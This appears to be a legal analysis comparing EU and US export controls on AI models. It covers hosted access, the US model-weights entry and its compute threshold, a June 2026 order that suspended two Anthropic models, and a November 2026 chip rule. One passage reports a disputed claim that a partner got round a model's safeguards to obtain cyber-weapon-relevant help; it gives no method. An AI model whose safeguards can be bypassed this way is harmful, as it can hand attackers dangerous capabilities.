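Suppose a German company runs a general-purpose model on servers in Frankfurt and sells access to a bank in Singapore, which uses it to answer customers' questions. Even if access is an export, the company needs no licence, because the model is unlisted and Articles 4 and 5 do not cover the bank's use. The same would be true if the bank bought the weights and ran them in Singapore. Using the model to detect fraud would not normally change this because, according to recital 8 of the regulation, purely commercial uses, including network security, generally do not raise the risks that Article 5 addresses.

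Suppose the customer is an arms maker in an embargoed state that wants the model to write guidance software for a rocket. The company should check sanctions first, because they may forbid the sale. Under Article 4, the strongest ground for control is that the rocket could carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, because the clause on such missiles covers any use in connection with their development. If the rocket could not carry such a weapon, the case is less straightforward, because the model stays in Frankfurt and the arms maker is not building it into a military item. But the code the model writes is software that the arms maker will build into the rocket. The company knows this, so it must notify BAFA and wait for a decision.

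A foreign interior ministry might want to identify speakers in secretly recorded phone calls. If the company sells the ministry only a general speech-to-text service, Article 5 does not apply, because the service was not specially designed for covert surveillance. If the company builds a tool for this purpose, it should first check whether the tool falls under the Annex I entry for communication monitoring software. If it does not, Article 5 may apply, because the calls come from a telecommunication system, the speakers do not know that anyone is analysing their calls, and surveillance is the tool's main purpose.

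The company must still find out what the ministry plans to do. The guidelines accept that police can use such tools lawfully, for example in criminal investigations with proper safeguards. The company must notify BAFA if it learns that the ministry intends to track opposition politicians. But the narrow reading of "making available" has its most troubling result in this case. If a court held that hosted access was not an export, the ministry could upload its recordings to Frankfurt and receive the results without the company needing a licence under Article 5.

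### Detecting transfers

Even where a control clearly applies, authorities may not know that a transfer has happened, because a company can send a weights file abroad over the same encrypted connection it uses for everything else. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on audits. In 2024, member states carried out only about one audit for every nine exporters registered to use general licences, according to European Commission figures. A company that sells only unlisted models may not be on any such register.

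Model access is easier to trace than a transfer of weights. The provider usually has account details, payment records and logs of prompts, and it can stop serving a customer whose use looks dangerous. Once a customer has the weights on its own machines, the provider has no logs of how they are used. Even with model access, a determined buyer can still hide behind a reseller or a false location, and an authority will see the logs only if it knows which company to ask.

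## How do US controls on AI models differ?

The United States has tried two controls on AI models, neither of which has an EU counterpart. From January 2025 to November 2026, its export control list had an entry for model weights, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026, the government also ordered one company to keep two named models from all foreigners, but withdrew the order 18 days later.

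### The list entry for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US dual-use export controls, created the entry for model weights, 4E091, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. US codes use the same categories and letters as Annex I, so the E shows that BIS classed weights as technology, a point the EU list leaves open.

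The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. To show how to count them, BIS used a simple one-layer network. Each learned parameter takes two operations when the network processes a piece of data and four more when training works backwards to adjust it, so

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of training data. Developers use the same formula as an estimate for language models, counting the data in tokens (words or parts of words). A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold. With half as many parameters it would need 6 × 10^25 and fall below it.

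Fine-tuning counted towards the total number of training operations, but collecting the data did not. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model was closed, those spent training it. A small model trained mostly on a frontier model's answers could therefore need a licence even if its own training used little compute.

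The entry exempted published weights. It also exempted models built on published weights, unless the extra training was very large (at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations). A third exemption covered closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if they could download a better one. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open models improved. The EU's public-domain exemption, by contrast, covers a published model but not a closed one of equal ability.

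Exporting weights covered by the entry required a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one. The main exception was for companies from 18 allies, which could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Ten of these allies were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Polish and Austrian companies did not qualify, even though EU law lets most dual-use items move freely between Poland, Austria and Germany.

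The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or API. The plan was to keep the model files in secure places and let customers abroad use the models remotely. The government stopped that kind of use in June 2026.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, although Harvard Law Review describes the announcement as a rescission. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, confirmed a year later that the rule was still there in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The entry for weights therefore still existed when Commerce acted in June 2026, but it would have been little use for controlling access by customers who never receive weights.

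### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Such a letter tells one company that a named export now needs a licence, and it takes effect without public consultation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

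The letter covered Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that the company had just released to the public. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

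The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic (reportedly Amazon) had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Sacks also said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. A single-source report suggested that officials feared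 a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

On 26 June Commerce partly relaxed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not relax the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that access to both models returned the next day.

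The government could also informally ask developers to limit a release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations, reportedly at the administration's request. Such a request needs no legal basis, but it puts more pressure on a company when a competitor has just received an export order.

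### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds in its letter. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

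The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual support.

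A more basic objection is that BIS had long told companies that remote use is not an export, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website in June 2026. Under these opinions, as summarised in Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company that hosts software on a US server exports nothing if foreign users cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Fable's customers were in that position because they received only answers. BIS can change its position, but a court would probably want it to explain why, given how long the industry had relied on the opinions.

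For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also had to show a deemed export, which is the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Unlike an engineer who opens a weights file, a customer who asks Fable to proofread a contract does not see the technology.

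Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress when Commerce sent the letter. Critics argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The argument has some force but is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

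The best case for Commerce starts with distillation. Restricting access to a model's weights achieves little if a rival can rebuild much of the model from its answers. BIS accepted part of this reasoning in a 2025 rule, which made developers count the compute used to train any closed model whose answers they used heavily. But the same rule did not restrict API access, which suggests that BIS did not then see distillation as a reason to treat every user as the recipient of an export.

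Commerce could also argue that if a model can find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them, some of its answers are dangerous enough to be controlled technology themselves, whether or not anyone copies the model. Hoefer makes the best argument for acting early: a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. Officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

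Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. The first is whether a model gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, and the second is simply whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test, as did the 2025 rule, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The June order makes more sense under the second test, which is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model.

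Commerce's position seems strongest for foreign employees who handle the model weights, though Rozenshtein notes that those may be the researchers the company needs to fix the problem. It is weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected. The emerging-technology ground avoids the country limits in section 744.22, but it too authorises controls on exports, so Commerce would still have to show that answering a prompt counts as an export.

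A court may never decide the point. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would seek an injunction. The company mainly argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute. It also argues that the models are "informational materials", which US sanctions law bars the government from restricting. This second argument looks weaker, because Commerce relied on export control law, which has no identical exemption.

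Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on its legality appears to have followed. The government can now argue that there is no order left for a court to cancel. Legion's best reply would be that Commerce could issue the same order again at any time.

### The November 2026 rule controls chips

BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule deals with remote access to chips, not to models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres, and under BIS's old opinions renting computing power was not an export.

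The rule closes much of this gap by controlling the supply of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, the same measure the EU uses for chips. That threshold equals 2,000 chips at the EU's listing threshold of 6,000 each.

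Data centres networked to work as a single unit count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

None of this requires a licence to send model weights abroad or let a foreigner use a chatbot. The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent several thousand chips to train their own models. It could still indirectly affect access to models if a data centre sets aside enough chips to run one for a Chinese customer. BIS has not made the June letter's broader theory a general rule, and its older opinions on hosted software still seem to apply for most purposes.

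### The two systems compared

| Point of comparison | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the control list | No entry | Entry 4E091 from January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced |
| Notice to a single company | Article 4 notice, for a weapons-related or military use | Is-informed letter, which in June 2026 covered all foreign persons |
| Foreigners inside the territory | Limited controls on technical assistance to temporary visitors | Release of controlled technology or source code is a deemed export |
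| Items made abroad | Generally outside the regulation unless exported from the EU | Covered in some cases if US technology or chips helped to make them |
| Who decides | Authority of the member state where the exporter is based | BIS, for the whole country |

Neither the EU nor the US control list now has an entry for model weights, but the United States could restore its entry much faster than the EU could add one. BIS created the US entry, 4E091, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, whereas the Commission needs shared commitments from the member states or new legislation. China, which does not belong to Wassenaar, proposed a list entry for weights in a draft of October 2026.

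An Article 4 notice and an is-informed letter both impose a licence requirement on a named company at once, and section 744.22, like Article 4, concerns particular uses. But Commerce combined section 744.22 with a general power over emerging technology, which Article 4 does not offer, and ordered a worldwide block. The closest EU equivalent is probably a national restriction under Article 9, though the member state would still have to show that model access is an export.

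The deemed-export rule matters most inside AI companies. If a laboratory in San Francisco employs an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, giving her controlled weights counts as an export to India. Under EU law, giving her the same file would not be an export if she lived and worked in Munich, because the test is her location rather than her nationality. The 2025 rule had exempted most employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export rule for weights. The June letter contained no such exemption, and a partial one followed two weeks later.

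US law also applies to items outside the United States. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, closed weights trained in Paris could have fallen under US jurisdiction if they passed the 10^26 threshold and the data centre used advanced chips subject to US rules. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that fine-tuning or compressing the model would not have removed it from US jurisdiction. This provision no longer covers any models now that 4E091 is gone, but the chip controls still apply in Europe. A German data centre that starts renting thousands of such chips to a Chinese company may need a US licence even if Germany's BAFA has no objection. The EU regulation gives BAFA no comparable authority over data centres in the United States.

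The number of authorities matters less than it seems, because a French developer would deal mainly with the French authority, which could send it a notice as quickly as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to Anthropic. But a French notice would not bind a German competitor, and the Commission could not issue one for the whole Union. In the US, other parts of government sometimes make the decisions that BIS issues. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

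### Europe as a customer

For most European companies, the more immediate risk is losing access to a model they buy from abroad. The June order cut off customers in Berlin and Madrid although nobody had accused them of anything, and they were not exempt even though the EU is an ally. HSF Kramer advises businesses that depend on American models to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

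Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI developer Mistral, warned in November 2026 that Europe could be cut off from foreign models. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so because Mistral sells a European alternative, but the June shutdown had already shown that access can end within hours. The Dual-Use Regulation offers no remedy because it governs exports from the EU and cannot require a foreign company to keep supplying the EU.
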